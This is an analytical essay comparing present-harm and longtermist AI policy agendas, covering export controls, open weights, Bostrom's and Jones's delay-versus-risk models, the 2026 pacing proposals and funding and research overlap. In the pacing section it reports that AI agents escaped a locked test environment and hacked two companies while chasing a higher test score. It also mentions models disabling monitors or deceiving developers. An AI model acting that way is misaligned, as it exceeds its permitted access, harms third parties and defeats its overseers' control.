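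Chip export controls restrict hardware before a model is trained on it. The United States has limited sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, under rules that have changed several times. A person worried about catastrophe might support the controls to keep dangerous capabilities in fewer hands, or oppose them because they could convince both countries that they are in a race. A person worried about biased software or intrusive cameras has little reason to care about chip controls, because those systems can run on much weaker chips. Broad controls could also make useful AI more expensive in countries that have done nothing wrong.

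Each camp is divided over limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't take them back or switch off a harmful copy. Victims of abusive imagery and people who fear engineered pandemics may both want limits for that reason. Tokson and colleagues see it as a benefit that laws about immediate harms might discourage open models.

But researchers outside the big companies rely on downloadable models to look for bias and to study how models go wrong. If only a few companies can run capable models, they gain power over everyone else, which many longtermists now fear. Kapoor and colleagues would add that restrictions won't hold for long. Of the ten measures, restricting downloadable models most clearly harms both aims, so it needs a specific danger to justify it. A proven ability to help design a pathogen would be a much better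 reason to restrict a model than the fact that people can download it.

Refuges are the simplest case because they are a pure longtermist good and don't regulate any AI system. Someone who wants to fix present harms would prefer almost any other use of the money.

### Whether regulation at every stage helps everyone

Tokson and colleagues, three law professors writing in Lawfare, argued in April 2024 that policymakers need not choose between present and future AI risks, and saw little reason to think that work on one would impede work on the other. They want regulators to oversee AI at every major stage, from design and training through deployment to later fine-tuning. They argue that rules against present harms make later rules about advanced AI easier to pass, because lawmakers can amend an existing law more easily than write a new one. They also argue that concern about catastrophe can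 bring money and attention to regulation that also deals with discrimination and privacy.

Their best example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Testers can use similar procedures to look for toxic output and to find out whether a model gives away dangerous information. But a red team that spends its time looking for racist jokes will not discover that a model can disable its monitor, and vice versa. Current laws require developers to assess catastrophic risks, so companies will pay for those tests first.

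Events since 2024 have weakened the claim about amending existing laws. California did not build its frontier law on a discrimination law, and New York and Illinois copied California's. Colorado and the EU did amend their use-based laws, but Colorado's amendments removed the law's central duty and the EU's added a delay of more than a year. In practice, American states have developed two separate kinds of AI law. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act, which focuses on catastrophic harm, with the many state laws and bills about bias and consumer deception.

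The frontier laws did not necessarily cause the retreat elsewhere. Colorado's Act faced a lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry, and the EU blamed its delay on late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The duties in New York's Act are also expressly additional to those in any other law, so a state can, at least on paper, have both kinds of rule.

Illinois's frontier law is the exception because, as Davis Wright Tremaine reports, it also reserves AI regulation to the state and overrides local rules. If courts read that clause broadly, Chicago could not require bias audits of hiring tools as New York City does, and the new law contains no comparable requirement. A measure against catastrophe would then block a measure against present harm, a conflict Tokson and colleagues thought unlikely. The clause has nothing to do with controlling dangerous models, so legislators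 could have left it out. A similar dispute over whether federal law should override state rules is much larger.

Another Illinois bill shows what a law written to serve both aims might look like. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, as introduced by Representative Daniel Didech, would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. The attorney general would run a single channel for reporting incidents involving either kind of system, and the bill also deals with whistleblowers. However, its outside audits would cover only large frontier developers, not chatbot providers.

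Tokson and colleagues are therefore right that the two aims rarely require opposite rules, but they overestimate how much one set of rules achieves for both. Oversight at every stage helps only with the dangers that overseers are required to look for.

### Ranking by urgency and consequence

A November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, starts from dangers instead of measures. Its contributors come from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei and from universities in several countries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the report's two leaders, co-wrote the 2019 paper that called the division between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake. The report does not cover military AI.

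It ranks situations by urgency and by potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how soon the chance to intervene will pass. Consequences depend on how many people the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. This gives four kinds of response:

- If a problem is urgent but each incident is fairly local, as with many frauds, authorities should contain it quickly and warn potential victims.
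- If effects build up slowly across society, as with changes in employment, they should monitor them for years and adjust early.
- If a danger is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for it before deployment and keep the means to shut the system down.
- If a problem is neither urgent nor widespread, ordinary quality checks and human review are enough.

A biased hiring tool at one company would fall under ordinary checks. If a vendor sold the same tool to thousands of employers, the error would spread quickly and need rapid containment. The frontier model belongs with the dangers that need testing in advance. The ranking thus assigns the hiring tool and the frontier model to different responses without treating either as unimportant, and cases should move within it as evidence changes.

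The report says that limited resources force trade-offs, but it gives no way to decide how much to spend on rapid response and how much on testing for rare disasters. A longtermist and someone who counts only people alive today would disagree about how much a harm's duration matters, so they could accept the same four categories and still propose very different budgets.

The four questions have a related limit, since they show who would support a measure but not how much good it does. The ranking and the questions work best together. For example, the ranking shows that a model that deceives its developer needs attention before release, and the question about triggers shows that many legal duties begin only at release. New York requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, but it keeps what they tell the state about internal use confidential.

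For most AI, the World Internet Conference asks only for tests, safeguards and the ability to intervene. For advances that could lead to superintelligence, it also asks that research proceed cautiously until developers have established that the systems are safe and controllable. Unlike reports and audits alone, this recommendation would slow developers down.

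## Where the aims conflict: how fast to build advanced AI

Whether to slow the development of superintelligence depends heavily on whose interests count. A longtermist can accept an enormous delay for a tiny gain in safety. People alive today have less reason to accept one, because many of them would die during the delay, including some whom better medicine might have saved.

### What a year's delay costs

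The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the longtermist side in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. Speeding up technology by even one second would then seem to do more good than almost any charity.

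But extinction would prevent all of those lives, not just one second's worth. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically delay technology only by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

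He already saw in 2003 that the answer changes if only existing people count. Some of them might live long enough to benefit from technology that stops ageing, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance of that below 1%. They would need the technology soon, so someone who cares only about existing people should emphasize speed more and weigh deaths from old age against deaths in a catastrophe.

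The two views differ widely on how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Suppose that advanced AI would end all ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. That share would die during a year's delay, while extinction would kill everyone. The delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, about 7.5 million times the cut that would justify it for Bostrom's longtermist.

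The gap is much smaller if humanity's future is short. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% a century, as in Thorstad's pessimistic example, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries after surviving this one. Removing one percentage point of risk would then justify only five years of delay, so a one-year delay would have to remove 0.2 points to be justified.

Whether a year of safety research can remove 0.75 points depends on how large the risk is. Suppose each year of research removes a tenth of the risk. A year's delay then removes one point from a 10% risk, which saves lives overall, but only half a point from a 5% risk, which loses lives overall. Both risk figures are medians from the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, and they come from differently worded questions, so the choice of wording could reverse the conclusion.

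The assumption that AI would prevent every ordinary death is also extreme. Assuming it would prevent fewer, or counting years of life instead of deaths, lowers the break-even point.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all ordinary deaths | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents half of them | 0.38 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of them | 0.075 points |
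| AI prevents all of them but adds only 10 years to each life, while extinction takes 40 years from each person | 0.19 points |

The figure in the last row is lower because most people who die in a given year are old and have fewer years to lose. If AI also reversed ageing, an 80-year-old would have as much to lose as a 20-year-old, and the figure would return to 0.75 points. Slow clinical trials alone don't lower the figure, because starting a year later also means finishing a year later.

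Giving some weight to future generations also lowers the break-even point. If losing them would be as bad as losing everyone now alive, extinction is twice as bad as when only people now alive count, and the delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by only 0.38 percentage points to break even.

### Bostrom's model for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a fuller calculation for existing people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately is better than never launching it if

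(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy as long as x is below 97.1%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33.3%.

Few people want to wait for ever, so a more useful model allows a delay while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch once the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

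(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400. The waiting times below also come from the paper, and the launch thresholds follow from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
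| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait before launching advanced AI makes sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary. But a short wait can leave a large risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, then in the model, the best time to launch is when there is still a 19% chance of killing everyone.

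That result depends heavily on the 2.5% death rate, which is more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%. Bostrom uses it because a constant 2.5% gives a life expectancy of 40 years. Real death rates start low and climb with age, so far fewer people would die during the next few years of waiting than in his model. Putting 0.75% into the formula lowers the 19% threshold to 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less once we allow for today's population getting older.

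Bostrom also finds that discounting future years of life at 3% favors longer waits, because the centuries people might gain count for less. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years. Assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good shortens many of the waits again.

He also suggests that a pause would be most useful just after AGI exists, because researchers can probably learn most about safety then, by testing the real system and using it to help with their work. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, then 25% for a year, then 5% for five years. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20%. He summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that when AGI is still years away, it is often better in his models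 to reach it sooner and pause before full deployment.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made some readers angry. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and counted the paper as an example. At 58, he has more to gain than most people from faster medical progress, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. On LessWrong, a critic expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. A reply defended studying one moral consideration at a time and said that the one in the paper need not settle how fast to build AI.

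That defence is reasonable, and Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. But the result makes it harder to justify a long pause without appealing to future generations. The cost-benefit case supports spending a lot on safety, but supports delay only while each extra year reduces risk enough.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

People might also accept some risk in order to become richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and adds a 1% risk of extinction. People should continue as long as

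δ × v ≤ g

where g is the extra growth, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6. With these numbers, people should stop when v reaches 10, because they will then have become rich enough that their lives are worth more to them than further growth.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which is usually measured by γ. Economists often assume "log utility" (γ = 1), where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Then v rises slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

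Jones's other model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. It gives the highest risk worth taking for several possible benefits.

| What AI brings | Near-log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption adds only a limited amount to a person's well-being. If AI also lengthens lives, people are weighing one chance of dying against another, so halving the death rate raises the risk they would accept from AI far more than unlimited wealth does.

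Jones then gives more weight to future people. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as a longtermist would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. Longtermism seems to favour the gamble here only because the choice is between adopting AI now and never adopting it. A longtermist could wait a century for a safer system and still give nearly all future generations the longer lives. Jones notes that delaying until the risk is lower may be best. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). After correcting an error in the code, he found that some pauses were optimal.

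Growiec and Prettner set a much stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their preferred settings are a γ of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI that raises growth to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for everyone should build AI that can do all human work only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. With log utility, the limit rises to 45%. Their model leaves out gains in life expectancy, which made a large difference to Jones's results.

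The 0.28% figure also depends on how rich the model assumes people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. People that rich would gain almost nothing from further growth, so almost no risk is worth taking. Jones puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the least developed countries. Using 50 in Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the threshold from 0.28% to about 9%. Their conclusion that society should be cautious may still be right, but the exact threshold isn't a reliable guide to policy.

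Whichever limit is right, the people who decide may not respect it. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and chief executives who are unusually willing to take risks will choose for everyone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept more risk than is best for humanity. Better safety techniques might then lead them to launch sooner, which could cancel some of the safety benefit.

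### Speed and present-day harms

People who put present-day harms first usually care more about how fast employers and governments adopt AI than about how fast laboratories develop it. They have good reasons to want some uses to spread slowly. If AI eliminated a tenth of jobs, retirements and ordinary job changes could absorb much of the loss over ten years but not over two. If AI turns out to explain the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, young workers would have the most to fear from rapid adoption.

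Weak institutions are another reason to deploy AI more slowly. If employers adopt biased hiring tools before the EU's postponed rules take effect, those tools can harm applicants who don't yet have the rules' protection. A benefits office that can't explain its software's decisions should probably not be using that software yet.

Other uses should spread faster. Holding back a diagnostic tool that has passed a proper trial leads to avoidable deaths, just as Kapoor and colleagues argue about self-driving cars.

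A pause in training frontier models would do little to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. It would leave a biased hiring tool in place and might delay a useful medical system. It would help more with harms that arise from each new generation of models, such as cyberattacks, and would give workers and regulators more time to adjust. The current-harms case therefore supports slower or faster deployment depending on the use, but only partly supports a general slowdown.

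Its concern for justice can even favour faster development. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving priority to the worst-off would therefore shorten the ideal delay. Jones similarly expects people on low incomes to be more willing to accept risk for higher living standards.

This argument assumes that the worst-off would get the benefits, which critics of the AI industry have good reason to doubt. If only a third of the people who would otherwise die could get the new treatments, a year's delay would cause a third as many deaths, and the break-even point in the illustration would fall from 0.75 to 0.25 points. Poor people can also object to someone in another country taking a deadly risk on their behalf.

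### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training in response.

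A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim more cautiously, as building the means to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatures.

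CNN reported that the purpose was to let safety and security measures catch up. After the hacking incident, Sam Altman similarly said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. These reasons fit the cost-benefit case, because people alive today would suffer if defences came too late. They also overlap with the current-harms case, since the agents had already attacked two companies. Neither requires longtermism, though many longtermists would support the letter.

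OpenAI's endorsement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it. The ability to slow down is useful even to someone who doesn't want to slow down yet. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they don't, rather than to fix a launch date in advance.

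Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants legislation that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside the laboratories and lets the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

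The outline's reasons concern the risks of frontier models, so it fits mainly with the cost-benefit and longtermist cases. Someone who counts only people alive today could accept the delay of 60 to 90 days fairly easily. In the illustration, that delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.12 to 0.18 percentage points. It is also a little shorter than the 3.6-month pause that is optimal in Bostrom's model when AGI is available immediately and the risk is 5%. A longtermist might want to wait much longer, as long as the extra time kept reducing the risk. Someone worried about biased hiring or lost jobs would gain little from the outline beyond some extra time.

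Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules for their own benefit, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. His objection resembles the accountability argument of people who put present harms first and distrust warnings from AI companies, though it rests on none of the three cases. It is a good reason to check whether the duties apply only to developers of the most dangerous models and whether the evaluators are independent of the companies, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong.

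In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Present customers can lose when rivals agree to hold back a product. A cost-benefit analysis should count both that loss and the catastrophes that a slowdown might prevent. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A law that applied to every developer would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying it instead of making a private agreement.

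A government pause also has dangers, several of which should worry longtermists too. Bostrom warns that work could move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Computing hardware could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance more suddenly afterwards. A strict global ban might become permanent, or require controls that push the world towards totalitarianism. Either outcome could cause the kind of lock-in that longtermists fear.

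Bostrom finds it more attractive for a company with a clear lead to pause on its own and use the lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead a developer now has is a few months at most, which limits how long the pause could last.

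## Whether the agendas compete for attention or can share a coalition

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. The *Nature* editorial that Price answered made this claim in 2023, when it asked for "serious discussion about actual risks". The claim is about cause and effect, so it could be true or false whether or not the danger of extinction is real.

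*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. In one version, warnings about existential risk increase hype and investment in AI, which then draw attention away from present harms. Either step could fail. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings, in which case the investment would have come without the warnings. More investment could also give people more reason to examine what AI is doing now.

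One agenda can crowd out the other only if both need the same scarce resource. That resource could be public concern, money, researchers' time or legislators' time, and the evidence differs for each.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether warnings change what people worry about. It reports three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read five news items about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing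 various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. The third study reused measures from the first two with a larger sample.

| Rating | Change in first or second study | Change in third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
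| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

These significance levels are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses tested. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction claim, and it did not recur. The third study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

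The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. Participants read a few headlines once, rather than years of news coverage. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

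In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) did make people choose. Several of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for rules on AI risks, including extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the message in each set that would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would be least likely to.

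Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk did worst overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so a badly written one can lower the theme's score a lot, as one sentence about an AI therapist did for mental health.

If existential risk is the least persuasive of the six themes, it probably isn't drawing attention away from the other five. Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concern about present harms to advance the long-term agenda. They suggest campaigning on jobs and children, then using the resulting pressure to win audits, safety tests and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They point out that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the best-known warnings about extinction, but rose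 in August 2025 after news of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

The campaigners admit that this plan could go no further than age limits for chatbots. They could also lose trust if parents who joined a campaign about children later learned that its organisers mainly cared about superintelligence. The organisers could avoid that by saying openly that they are concerned about both children and superintelligence.

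None of these surveys can show what legislators do. Respondents give up nothing by favouring two bills, but a committee may have time for only one. People also hold many opinions that don't affect their vote. Seismic's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, yet respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and organised interests mostly decide the policy. Warnings about extinction could therefore influence a few senators without changing public opinion.

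### Money

Funders concerned with catastrophe spend much more than the best-known alliance of public-interest funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists eleven funders of AI safety. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $540 million, and its forecasts for 2026 to about $1.8 billion.

On the other side, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, have promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* reports that each foundation must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts, work and personal security.

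| Funders | Period | Amount | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven AI safety funders | 2025 | About $540 million | Coefficient Giving's public grants ($400 million) and estimates for the others |
| The same funders | 2026 forecast | About $1.8 billion | $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation |
| Humanity AI | Five years | $500 million | Members' spending across all five areas |
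| Humanity AI's pooled fund | May 2026 | $18 million | $8 million awarded and $10 million set aside for an open call |

The pooled figures come from Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Members also give separately, and MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* describes one such set of grants.

If Humanity AI spends its money evenly, it will spend $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the safety funders gave in 2025. That comparison is rough. The bulletin's numbers are often best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Longview's forecast is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's share also covers AI's effects on young people, which many would call a present harm. Humanity AI's total includes arts and education projects that have little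 to do with regulation, but leaves out spending by everyone else who works on present harms, such as equality bodies, privacy regulators and legal charities.

Even an exact funding ratio would not show that one side took money from the other, because that depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health, including malaria, vitamin A deficiency and clean water. If they gave less to AI safety, more of that money would probably go to malaria than to bias audits. AI safety may well compete for their money with the needs of people alive today, but mainly with needs that have little to do with AI.

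Grants for work on present AI harms also grew after warnings about extinction became prominent in early 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. There is no sign that funding collapsed, though ChatGPT's success may explain the growth, and the grants might have grown faster without the warnings.

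Staff may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is hiring aggressively but still lacks the capacity to carry out its plans. If someone who understands both AI models and government can choose between a safety group and a civil rights group, the better-funded group has an advantage. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

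The source of the money could cause more trouble for a coalition than the amount. In November 2025, Forbes India valued Tuna and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic at about $500 million. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel the impression of a conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next big increase in AI safety funding depends on two stock-market listings. Groups that see the AI companies as the main problem have reason to be wary of partners whose budgets rise with those companies' share prices.

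### Research

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 papers at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. If people in two camps of about this size chose co-authors at random, roughly half of collaborations would be within one camp.

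Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of the authors in this network, all of whom had at least two papers, count as "mixed". The headline figure of 83.1% seems to leave these people out or assign them to a side. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within their own camp, and those two percentages combine to exactly 83.1% if every author belongs to one camp or the other. The separation would look less stark if the calculation treated mixed authors as a separate group.

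Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the camps fragile, because 58% of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, whatever their subject. Their measure of distance is more convincing, because 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

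Co-authorship shows who works together, but not who reads whose papers, who signs the same open letter or who would support the same bill. Heart surgeons and cancer specialists also seldom write papers together, and that isn't evidence of hostility between them.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied what is written about AI safety in AI ethics papers, and about AI ethics in AI safety papers. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, some of which came from the websites of laboratories and researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it dealt with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high.

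| Category | Deals with the other field | Combines ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Of the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected, fewer than one in a hundred attacks the other field. Of the 32 that do, 26 are from AI ethics, where some argue that fear of losing control assumes AI works better than it often does. The dispute is much more visible in newspapers than in research, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss arguments on social media and online forums.

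"Disengagement" is a misleading name for the largest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores show only that a paper doesn't discuss them much. Someone writing about image recognition in bad weather has no particular reason to mention racial bias, so leaving it out isn't a refusal.

The model's judgements are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the second comparison was not independent. They checked only 100 of the roughly 3,400 papers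 in the disengaged group. If the model had misjudged 1% of that group, about 34 papers would be in the wrong category, which is more than the total number of confrontational papers. Such errors wouldn't change the broad pattern but might substantially change the small counts.

Both studies found that safety and ethics research are separate, but that doesn't show that one takes attention from the other. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so neither field dominated at these conferences. Testing for distraction would require following individual researchers to see whether they left one subject for the other.

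Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that, outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters of the papers from each field discuss what tests of AI systems can prove. An ethics researcher may object that a benchmark doesn't measure what it is supposed to, while a safety researcher may doubt that a probe of a model's inner workings detects honesty. Both would want a law on audits to specify what counts as a valid test.

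### Political time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open whether existential risk affects institutions' agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

The record since 2023 is mixed. That May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better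 suited to bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes do address bias and misinformation.

Since then, American states have passed frontier AI laws while Colorado and the EU have weakened or postponed rules against bias. The distraction claim predicts this pattern, but Colorado has no frontier AI law that could have taken up its legislators' time.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

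Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that the two camps support the same policies without having to agree on why. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where judges can agree on a ruling without sharing a theory of justice. Their best example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different religions and philosophies supported.

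"Bridging the Gap: The Case for an 'Incompletely Theorized Agreement' on AI Policy" argues that the two camps can cooperate without settling their underlying disagreement if it is unlikely to be resolved soon and the practical problem is urgent. It also argues that any agreement should stay close to a specific policy. Two groups that both endorse "responsible AI" may still have agreed on nothing specific enough to lobby for, such as a particular safety test.

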